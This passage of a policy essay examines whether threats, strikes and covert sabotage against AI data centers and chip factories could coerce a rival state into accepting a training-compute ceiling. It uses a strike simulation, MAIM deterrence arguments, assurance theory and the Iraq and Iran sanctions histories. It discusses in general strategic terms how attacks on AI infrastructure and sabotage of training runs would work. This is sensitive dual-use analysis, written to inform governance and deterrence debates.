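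The author then forecasts how much compute each country will have, taking the global growth rate from Romeo Dean's compute forecast and using Epoch AI's data to help divide the total between countries and sites. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack, because the author assumes that the United States has partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. A model of software progress, also from the AI Futures Project, is used to estimate how much compute improves algorithms, since researchers need chips for experiments and for the AI systems that increasingly help to run them. Finally, the author removes the destroyed chips from the forecast and calculates how much later the defender reaches each milestone.

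| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the defender's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50–90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | The leading chip factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both | Peak delay not much longer, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, plus 90% of the new compute that comes online each month | Much the largest delay |

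Destroying existing data centers achieves little because the supply of chips is growing fast. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it but leaves the factories alone. The stock is back to its old size in seven months. After two years it is 8.1 times the old size instead of 9 times, which puts the country about five weeks behind where it would have been without the attack.

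Chip factories are a better target. Fewer than a dozen plants make and package the most advanced chips, and the author estimates that destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years. But an attack on them works best early, when most of the chips the defender will need do not yet exist. By the time a government has seen clear evidence of danger in powerful models, the defender has already installed most of those chips.

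In the maximal scenario, the attacks never stop. If the attacker in the tripling example also destroyed 90% of all new chips, the country would have a tenth of its planned chips and its hardware would run about 2.1 years behind schedule for as long as the attacks continued.

The defender can also make up much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. The author assumes that the government gives 90% of them, and 90% of any chips added later, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for AI research. In the simulation, this nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

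A hypothetical case shows how pooling can offset the loss of chips. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's compute. The author assumes that such a company uses 37% of its compute to serve customers, which leaves 63% for research, or about 16% of the national total. An attacker then destroys 80% of all the country's chips. If the company receives 90% of what is left, it has 18% of the original national total, slightly more than it used for research before the attack. When the attacker hits only the supply chain, pooling can leave the company with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The author gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens Washington into giving its leading laboratory more compute.

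The author expects attacks on compute to delay a determined defender by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is no more than three years in any scenario. The attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, and some might have several data halls or power connections to destroy separately. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues put the number of targets in the hundreds, and conclude that neither country could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

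The simulation's author considers an American attack on China enormously difficult and a Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible. China would have more targets to hit and less ability to strike overseas, and attacking the American supply chain would cut off Nvidia chips that Chinese developers rely on.

### What the delays depend on

In the simulation, the defender refuses to give way, keeps to its construction schedule and pays whatever that costs. Real investors and insurers might be less willing to back buildings that are missile targets, and progress would then slow further unless the government replaced their money. The assumption is still useful for judging a coercive threat, because the simulated delay is part of what a determined government would suffer if it refused.

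Software progress matters at least as much as willpower. If training methods became three times as efficient every year regardless of the attacks, a country held to a tenth of its planned chips would be only about one year behind in effective compute, rather than 2.1 years. In the simulation, losing chips slows research, which lengthens the delay. The author also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that larger runs had gained much more from them, so losing large clusters may do more harm than the simulation suggests.

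The three-year limit also depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce still better AI systems. If that feedback is weak, attacks late in the process would cause a longer delay. The estimates cover only attacks on compute, leaving out the killing or recruitment of researchers and the loss of electricity for other reasons.

Most of these corrections would make the delays longer, but none would make a delay permanent unless the attacker kept destroying new data centers indefinitely. A ceiling meant to last therefore depends on the target's consent.

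A state that consents to the threshold may also be increasingly tempted to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause in frontier development between the United States and China, during which both sides' compute keeps growing. In its calculation, a follower six months behind the leader takes 12 months to catch up in secret. A follower with as much compute as the leader takes only 4.4 months, and deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A ceiling on training runs does not restrict chip purchases, so a threat that was just sufficient in the first year may not be sufficient in the third.

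### Making the attack fit the demand

A campaign against several dozen data centers and factories would destroy much of what the demand allows the target country to keep. Its officials would have trouble believing that the dispute was over the size of training runs if the attacker had also just shut down AI services used by hospitals and banks.

An attack on chip factories fits the demand even less well. It has to come early to be of much use, possibly before the target has trained anything above 10^26 FLOP, and it also cuts off chips for uses unrelated to training. In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys new data centers regardless of their purpose. This amounts to a ban on large data centers, and a government would reasonably take that ban to be the real demand.

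Sabotage could target violations of the threshold much more precisely. An attacker with access to a developer's systems might corrupt only training runs that exceed 10^26 FLOP, leaving smaller runs and customer services untouched. After two or three failures and a private message, the target's engineers would understand where the limit was. Both governments could keep the matter quiet, which would make it politically easier for the target to give way.

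Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it, because a state will take the risk of failure into account. That is reasonable for discouraging a project in general, but to enforce a particular compute ceiling, the attacker has to make clear that the sabotage was a response to exceeding it. A developer that blames a failed run on faulty chips will start again, and one that suspects sabotage but has received no message can't tell whether a smaller run would be safe from attack.

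Selective sabotage also does limited damage. The target loses a few months of work on one model and learns where its security is weak. According to the simulation's write-up, exploiting a software flaw tends to use it up, because the defender then repairs it. After a few incidents, companies might disconnect their most important clusters from outside networks and screen their staff properly. The attacker would then have to find new ways in or move up MAIM's escalation ladder towards physical strikes, and the attack would match the demand less with each step up.

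There may be a middle course, such as cutting the power to one very large training site and offering to leave it alone once the developer accepts the ceiling. The damage would be visible and mostly reversible, and the target would still have a great deal to lose. A target can save only what is still intact, so a coercer that begins by wrecking most of the data centers has less to offer in return for compliance.

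### When halting costs as much as being attacked

Even a well-aimed threat may give the target little reason to comply. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that halts its AI development loses essentially as much as one that is attacked, because both lose the program. The target might then prefer to continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack could prevent its rival from attacking, so resistance offers a chance of a very large gain. David Abecassis of MIRI likewise doubts that an attack would harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

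If the simulation is roughly right, the argument is even stronger against a demand for a permanent halt. A state that complied would lose its program permanently to avoid an attack that would set it back a few years. This would be the larger loss, unless the attack also threatened things outside the program.

Under a ceiling, compliance stops only the target's training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An attack on its data centers would interrupt those runs along with smaller runs and inference, since the same chips do all three. A government that benefits mostly from running models therefore has a good reason to accept the ceiling. A government that mainly wants to build the most powerful system in the world has less reason to accept it.

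Suppose again that an unrestricted program is worth 100 and that the target loses 5 by giving way in public. Suppose also that an attack would destroy half the value of the activities the ceiling permits, but only 30% of the value of those it forbids, because large runs can resume after a delay. These figures are invented. The last column is derived from the condition for compliance, which is that the damage, multiplied by the target's trust that the coercer will stop, must exceed what the target loses by complying.

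| Value of what the ceiling forbids | Cost of complying | Damage from an attack | Trust needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 48 | 31% |
| 40 | 45 | 42 | Full trust is not enough |
| 80 | 85 | 34 | Full trust is not enough |

The ceiling is an answer to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in the top row but not in the other two. The difference shows when a government pools its chips. If it takes them from paying customers to continue its research, it gives up the commercial services that the ceiling would have let it keep. It evidently values the forbidden training runs more, so threatening its chatbots will not make it comply.

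It is uncertain which row describes China, but Mazarr's account of Chinese thinking suggests one near the top. He reports that most Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and consider the spread and practical use of AI as important as the quality of the best model. They also expect open-source models, even less powerful ones, to bring lasting advantages in global markets. A government with these views could accept a ceiling near its current frontier without abandoning its main plans.

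Wildeford and Delaney give two further reasons why falling behind might be bearable. A state could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a rival with better AI, so falling behind would not have to mean subjugation. It could also steal the leader's models, as China very likely could if it wanted to. Because running a stolen model requires no large training run, theft would make a training-compute ceiling easier for the target to accept but less useful to the coercer.

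The target may also come to share the coercer's fears. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to find that growing risks of misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A government that thinks its own largest training runs might get out of control gives up less by stopping them. That belief moves the government up the table even if the threatened damage stays the same.

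An attack could just as well move the target down the table, because governments that had treated AI mainly as a source of growth might conclude that they need the strongest possible system to protect themselves. The simulation's author expects a defender to disperse its leading projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence supervision, and to prioritize capabilities that could defeat the attacker. The coercer would then have raised the value of the training runs it wanted the target to give up. This is a strong reason to make the offer before the first strike.

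### Steering a rival away from the riskiest methods

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a rival that will never stop pursuing superintelligence. They would aim the most serious threats at especially dangerous methods, above all recursion (fully automated AI research). The rival would then have a reason to take a less risky route. On this view, it could keep most of its program by changing its methods, so it would lose much less by complying than by being attacked.

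Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that resistance is expensive. A state that keeps racing has to protect its data centers, staff and supply chains, which leaves less money for research. If it does this while refusing to negotiate, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile and can prepare for worse. They doubt that any state facing such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. They intend the strategy only to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can agree on verification.

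This answers the equal-cost argument fairly well, because it rejects the assumption that a target loses everything whether it complies or is attacked. A training-compute ceiling has the same advantage, but it may push the rival towards recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja most want to discourage. A rival barred from training larger models has more reason to have its existing ones search for better training methods.

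A coercer could add a ban on fully automated research, but an outsider would struggle to verify compliance. The coercer could also set the ceiling low enough to limit the quality of the models doing the research, but this would require a rollback that the target is less likely to accept. The ceiling therefore works best for steering a rival whose most dangerous option is a very large training run.

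Protection takes resources from research, but once it is in place, attacks do less damage. Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain by attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, similarly call for a more resilient AI ecosystem, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If China did the same, an American threat would be less effective. Dispersed and hidden clusters would also be harder to inspect, so a government that later accepted the ceiling would have trouble proving its compliance.

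### When a state would consider a preventive attack

A preventive attack is one that a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for such attacks over AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge war unlikely, but more likely to be launched to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

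Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI quotes a framework with four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

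The strike simulation is mainly relevant to how well an attack would work and how much it would require. If a state could delay its rival for years by hitting a handful of sites, it might try a limited strike along with an offer to negotiate. Having to hit dozens of sites for the same delay makes an attack less attractive and much harder to present as limited. Leaders who had seen such estimates would probably be more cautious, though they might still act on a mistaken belief that one or two data centers mattered more than all the others.

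A leader who expects the decisive moment in AI development within a year, and a permanent advantage for whoever gets there first, may place a high value on even a six-month delay. Such a leader has the strongest motive to attack but little need for the target to agree to a compute threshold, since the delay would be enough to win. A leader who expects slower progress has more use for a lasting threshold but less reason to risk a war for it.

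An attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI would also come with a demand that is hard to accept. The target might be able to meet a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP without dismantling anything, particularly if its largest training runs were still below that level. But it would be giving up the runs most likely to help it match a rival that already had AGI and had just used force against it. In the table's terms, the forbidden part of its program would be worth far more than 10.

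## Whether the target would believe that compliance ends the coercion

Even a government that finds a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP tolerable has no reason to accept it if it expects the attacks to continue anyway. In the condition for compliance, qD > (A − B) + H, q is the probability the target assigns to the coercer stopping once the target complies. The coercer can choose D, the damage it threatens, but q depends on how much the target trusts it.

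### Why strong states struggle to promise restraint

Powerful states often fail at coercion. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025), a political scientist at Brown University, cites three counts of American threats, with success rates of 18%, 29% and 31%. He argues that targets often believe the threat but doubt that giving in will spare them, whereas the usual explanation is that they think the threat is a bluff or that they can bear the pain. He calls the difficulty of reassuring them the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable, such as recruiting allies or passing sanctions laws, tend to weaken the promise to stop, because they make the punishment harder for the coercer to call off.

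A target that would lose 15 units by accepting a ceiling and 48 in an attack will comply only if it sees at least a 31% chance (q) that compliance will end the coercion. Doubling the threatened damage to 96 lowers the required chance to 16%. But if preparing the larger attack cuts q by more than half, the larger threat works less well than the smaller one.

Some coercers make demands only as cover for a war they have already chosen. Sincere coercers can also end up punishing a target that complied, and Pauly describes three ways this happens. A coercer may tie several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one brings no relief. South Africa's apartheid government refused to give up its nuclear program partly because it expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. Someone else, such as an ally or a legislature, may be able to punish the target independently. Finally, the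 concession may reveal something that makes the coercer more suspicious.

A coercer can do something about all three. It can attach a separate punishment to each demand, restrain those who might spoil the deal, and show the target how much it already knows. British and American officials took the last approach with Libya in 2003, when they shared intelligence about its secret nuclear purchases so that Muammar Qaddafi would see how little a confession would reveal. He gave up the program, but eight years later American and British air power helped topple him. Any government considering a compute ceiling will know that history.

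Pauly finds that 15 of 21 attempts to coerce states over nuclear programs won some concession, though he counts partial and temporary concessions.

A coercer's power makes its promise to stop after compliance harder to believe. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave a representative sample of Americans a hypothetical dispute in which China made demands of the United States, varying China's relative power and its record of restraint in past disputes. Greater power made China's threats more credible but its promises less credible, while a record of restraint made the promises more credible. Respondents were more willing to comply when they believed both the threats and the promises. Citizens' survey answers are only a rough guide to how leaders behave, but the study puts Americans in the position of the target, and the country with the largest known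 training run would be an obvious target for a compute ceiling.

Todd Sechser attributes strong states' failures at coercion to their targets' fear of further demands. A weak target may resist even a modest demand to look tough and discourage the next one. He found that targets resisted more when the challenger was nearby, could project power or had been aggressive towards them before. Cebul and colleagues, who build on his work, think the target's reasoning may be simpler. If a target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, it gains nothing by yielding.

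Fear of further demands can lead a target to refuse an offer it would otherwise accept. Suppose again that the target loses 15 with each concession. Suppose also that after each one the coercer makes another demand of the same size with probability p, and that the target expects to give in every time. Its expected total loss is 15/(1 − p), which is 30 if p is 50% and 75 if p is 80%. It would lose 48 in an attack, so it should refuse the first demand if it thinks p is above about 69%.

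Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus studied when an explicit promise helps. As Cebul and colleagues describe their model, leaders suffer politically at home if they break a public assurance. Such an assurance can therefore help settle a crisis by making the challenger willing to accept a smaller share of the disputed good. According to Pauly, Kydd and McManus recommend these assurances when war would otherwise result. Much depends on whether voters punish leaders who break their word to an enemy, and Cebul and colleagues are not sure that they do.

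A promise can also fail because the balance of power changes after a state makes it. James Fearon set out this problem in a 1995 paper on why rational states fight, and Delaney applies it to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* If a strong state has an 80% chance of winning a war, the weak one could hand over about 80% of what is at stake, and both would avoid the destruction of war. But no authority can hold them to that bargain. If one side will be much stronger in a few years, it will then want better terms, and the other may prefer to fight before that happens.

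Delaney thinks advanced AI makes this problem especially severe, because a state that gained a decisive advantage could ignore every promise it had made earlier. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain such an advantage. A reader who had looked into the same question put the chance below 10% and said most governments would be sceptical of the idea. The target's decision depends more on what its own leaders believe than on which estimate is right.

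### The promise behind a compute ceiling

A compute ceiling makes the target weaker relative to the coercer for as long as it lasts. If the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and the coercer's largest run is now 10^27 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, that run is 10 times the target's limit at the start, 50 times after one year and 250 times after two. The coercer would then have much less to fear from breaking its promise to end the coercion.

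*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) covers a closely related problem, which is how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government can back a promise by arranging to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. The penalty has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain by cheating, and AI might make that gain enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge change or become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Well before a two-year ceiling expired, for example, an American election could bring in a president who never liked the deal.

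The coercer may also remain afraid after the rival complies, because the rival can still run its existing models and look for better methods. If the rival then releases a model that seems too good to have been trained with the permitted compute, some of the coercer's intelligence officers will suspect a hidden cluster. Honest disclosure could also raise suspicion, because a rival that declares its data centers and past runs, including one that the coercer had missed, shows that it can keep secrets from the coercer.

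Under Pauly's remedy, the coercer would say in advance which training runs and sites it knows about. This would reassure the rival but might expose the spies who found them.

If the coercion takes the form of covert sabotage, the target may be unable to tell whether it has ended. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and if faulty chips ruin one a month after the deal, the engineers may well blame foreign hackers. The inspection schemes proposed for compute limits check what the target is doing, and would not show whether the attacker had left the target's systems. To be trusted, the coercer might therefore have to disclose how it got in and give up that route for good.

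Better training methods give the coercer a reason to resume its coercion, and both governments can see this in advance. In Fearon's account, the side that grows stronger is tempted to break the bargain. Under a compute ceiling, the coercer could be tempted even as the target fell further behind, because the target's models would still be getting more dangerous in absolute terms.

A state that forces its rival to stay at or below 10^26 FLOP while its own companies train at 10^27 also appears to be seeking dominance, which invites sabotage under MAIM. The state might reply that it only fears losing control of AI, but a runaway system would endanger everyone, whichever country built it. Exempting its own training runs would therefore cast doubt on that explanation, and the target might conclude that it should attack first.

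The target would not be much reassured to hear that private companies, not the government, were doing the larger runs. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

The United States and China also have disputes over trade and chip exports. If export controls serve several purposes, they could remain in place even after Beijing meets the compute ceiling. An allied government with its own hackers could also continue the sabotage after Washington had stopped, and Beijing might not be able to tell which government was responsible.

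### Making the promise more believable

A coercer who lowers an exact public threshold has at least visibly changed the terms, and allies that supported the original figure would have a clear reason to withdraw their support.

Visibility is less certain to restrain the coercer. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other countries can punish bad faith only as long as the coercer needs something from them. The two sides could give the exact terms only to a few other governments whose goodwill the coercer values, while the target announces a pause in its own words, to spare it some of the embarrassment of a public demand.

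A neutral body could certify compliance. The coercer could then no longer justify continuing by simply asserting that the target was cheating, and other countries would have grounds to lift their own sanctions. But a certificate would not bind a coercer that had decided to attack anyway.

Lifting the coercion in stages reduces what the target risks by trusting the coercer. If the target loses 15 units of value by accepting a ceiling, and the two sides exchange concessions in five equal steps, the target loses only 3 if the coercer cheats at the first step. A limit on training doesn't divide easily into equal steps, but the measures around it can be staged. The target might halt its current run in return for electricity to the data center, declare its large clusters in return for some chip imports, and admit inspectors in return for the rest. Export controls suit this approach better than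 bombing because the coercer can relax them gradually.

Other remedies change the terms of the bargain. The coercer could accept the same ceiling, which would stop the gap from growing and make it no longer appear to be seeking dominance, though the United States would have to cut its own largest training runs. Mazarr wants Washington to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, but he concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation* proposes applying pressure only towards arrangements that leave both sides safer and richer, on the theory that visible benefits for the target make the coercer's intentions more credible.

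### Iraq and the 150-kilometre limit

For both Iraq and Iran, relief from sanctions depended partly on meeting a numerical technical limit. On April 3, 1991, a few weeks after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which prohibited Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The resolution also tied the existing trade embargo to Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war, so relief mattered a great deal to it.

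Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but did so secretly and kept too few records to prove it later. Pauly draws on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, which American forces captured in 2003. They show that the government usually admitted what it thought the inspectors already knew and hid the rest, for fear that new admissions would bring more punishment. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring in the hope that the Council would lift the sanctions at once, but the Council kept them in place.

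In August 1995, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programs, fled to Jordan and told foreign officials what he knew. Iraq responded by leading inspectors to boxes of documents on his chicken farm. In a review after the 2003 invasion, the CIA concluded that this had been a genuine attempt at full disclosure. At the time, the disclosure convinced Western governments that Iraq was skilled at deception and had probably hidden more.

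Meanwhile, the conditions for lifting the sanctions were changing. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance by easing the sanctions gradually, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, went further, rejecting the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction and speaking of a successor to Saddam's government. In October 1998 Congress made removing that government official policy.

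Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating in August 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December.

Saddam Hussein let inspectors back in late in 2002, as an American invasion force assembled. They found that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying the missiles on March 1, 2003. Shortly before the invasion started on March 20, President Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. According to Pauly, Bush had said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left.

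The range limit worked fairly well. A missile that flies 180 kilometres exceeds it by 20%, just as a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds a ceiling of 10^26, and differs only in degree from a missile that complies. Inspectors could still establish the violation, and Iraq could remedy it while they watched. This didn't affect the outcome, because American leaders had stopped treating disarmament as enough. Cebul and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought the Bush administration had undercut its own threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed. A government that announces a compute ceiling while its ministers call for the fall of the rival government would make the same mistake.

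Iraq contributed to the problem by lying to inspectors for years, which gave the Americans reason to doubt it even when it was telling the truth. Pauly also acknowledges that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted the inspectors in 2002, when he had little reason to expect relief. A severe enough threat can evidently get some compliance from a target that does not trust the coercer.

### Iran and the 3.67% limit

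The Obama administration took the assurance problem more seriously with Iran. It separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights, and arranged for legislation that limited Congress's ability to block sanctions relief. It also tried to keep Israel from attacking alone. At one point a different American official visited Israel every week, partly because the Israelis were unlikely to start a war while one was there. In 2015 Iran agreed, among other limits, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%.

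President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although his administration had repeatedly certified that Iran was complying. The administration reimposed the nuclear sanctions and issued twelve demands that also covered missiles and Iran's activities abroad. The other parties to the deal objected, but their support was of little use to Tehran because the United States threatened to penalise foreign companies that traded with Iran.

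What followed was a rough test of whether economic pressure alone produces compliance. When Iran made its concessions between 2013 and 2015, its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. By 2020 they were below half a million. Iran was under more economic pressure than when it had agreed to the limits, but it responded by enriching beyond them. Pauly attributes the difference to lost trust. Another possible explanation is that Iran wanted leverage for the next negotiation, but this fits the 2021 talks less well, because they settled most of the technical questions and then stalled over Iran's request for a written guarantee that no later president would leave the agreement. A senior American official called the request "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

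After Trump returned to office, the United States was inconsistent about the enrichment limit it wanted. In April 2025 his envoy, Steve Witkoff, said in a television interview that Iran did not need to enrich beyond 3.67%, but the next day he said it had to eliminate enrichment. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A ceasefire took effect on June 24, according to Al Jazeera's *US, Israel bomb Iran* (2026), and eight days later Iran's president signed a law that halted cooperation with the IAEA. Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* that the UN sanctions waived under the 2015 deal came back into force in September.

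The strikes made it much harder to find out what Iran was doing. IAEA inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment site at Isfahan on the day the Israeli attack began, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Five months later the agency still did not know exactly where the site was or whether it contained nuclear material. By early 2026 the agency could not tell whether Iran had stopped enriching, as the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported, and this left room for another accusation.

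The United States and Iran held three rounds of talks in February 2026. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday 2026) lists the American demands: that Iran dismantle three nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium, and accept terms that would never expire. Iran offered, among other things, to cut enrichment to 1.5% or pause it for some years. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said after the last round on February 26 that a deal was within reach.

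American and Israeli strikes began two days later and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program, and that the head of the IAEA saw no organised effort to build a weapon. American officials said Iran had not negotiated seriously, had turned down free reactor fuel and had refused to discuss its missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues instead that Witkoff had misunderstood and misdescribed what Iran was offering.

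For a time, the war had no end state that Iran could have met. Trump called for unconditional surrender on March 6, and a week later said the war would end when he felt it in his bones, according to Outlook India's *US-Iran interim deal faces first test after Switzerland peace talks postponed*. After a ceasefire in April, the United States softened its terms. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* reported in May that Trump might accept a 20-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, and by June he was talking about 15 years.

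On June 17 the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that committed both countries to refrain from force and left enrichment to a final agreement they hoped to reach within 60 days. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said his country was not bound by the memorandum. The truce broke down about two weeks later, when the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships and retaliated.

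| Date | Terms on enrichment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No higher than 3.67%, with other limits | The United States left in 2018 |
| April 2025 | Witkoff mentions 3.67%, then elimination | Israeli and American strikes in June |
| February 2026 | US: a permanent end. Iran: 1.5%, or a pause of some years | American and Israeli strikes two days after the last talks |
| May 2026 | Trump suggests a 20-year suspension | Further talks |
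| June 2026 | Trump suggests 15 years; the memorandum postpones the question | Fighting resumes within weeks |

The United States and Iran still had no settlement in early December. RFE/RL reported that Vice President Vance had asked for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, a phrase that gives Iran no number to meet, and that some Iranians were openly calling for a bomb. Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as seeking an agreement that would ensure "there was no further war". Semblen's *Trump and Araghchi comment on US-Iran deal* (2026) reports that Trump said on December 1 he was no longer looking for an agreement and that the naval blockade of Iran would last as long as necessary. Araghchi said "There is no trust" five days later, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates*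 (2026).

Because the 3.67% enrichment limit was a specific number, anyone could see that Iran was observing it until 2018 and that the United States left the deal anyway. Washington lost some support from its partners as a result, but neither the clear limit nor inspectors' certification of Iran's compliance kept it in the deal. Relief in stages has been tested less. The 2026 memorandum promised some relief at the start by allowing Iran to sell oil, but fighting broke out before the two sides had got far.

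It is also not clear that force obtained better terms. Iran had already offered to pause enrichment before the February strikes, and in June it was still willing to do so, but for a shorter period than the Americans wanted. The bombing destroyed equipment that no agreement had removed, but the Americans' stated demand changed more than Iran's offer, from a permanent ban to 15 years.

### How a compute ceiling differs

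Iraq and Iran could do little to punish the United States for breaking its word, whereas China could do a great deal. Pauly expects threats between equals to be more reassuring because each side can retaliate if the other cheats. China's government might therefore put q higher than Iran's would, at least at first. A ceiling on China alone would gradually weaken its ability to retaliate if AI turned out to be as important for military power as the coercer feared.

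Misplaced trust would also do the target less harm at first. Iraq could not get its missiles back, and Iran spent years building up the uranium that Washington wanted it to hand over. A country that accepts a ceiling on training keeps its chips, so its engineers can resume larger runs if the coercer cheats. Demands to destroy chips or close factories would instead leave the target exposed for years.

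The coercer would have better reasons to break its promise than the United States had to leave the Iran nuclear deal. The deal's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment kept Iran about as far from weapons-grade uranium in 2018 as in 2015, and the United States left because a new president disliked the deal. A training limit of 10^26 FLOP, by contrast, would protect the coercer less after three years. Even an honest government would then face pressure to ask for more, so its original promise would have to include an end date or a rule for changing the number.

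A temporary ceiling may be hard for the coercer to justify to its own public, even though a temporary promise is the easiest for the target to believe. The American insistence in February 2026 on terms without an expiry date suggests this difficulty.

The coercer's own program matters more with AI than it did in either case. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and a cap on Iranian enrichment did not make them more dangerous to Iran. But each year of one-sided restraint on AI would widen the gap between the two countries' largest models. The target would have to trust the coercer to stop its attacks and not to exploit the lead it gained from the ceiling.

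If the coercer is the United States, its rival will also judge it by what happened to Iraq, Libya and Iran. Cebul and colleagues think a powerful state needs a record of restraint to make its promises credible, and the United States could not build one during a crisis. But it could suspend its attacks before the rival complied. It would give up little by doing so, because it could resume them, and the rival would have some evidence that the people making the promise could keep it.
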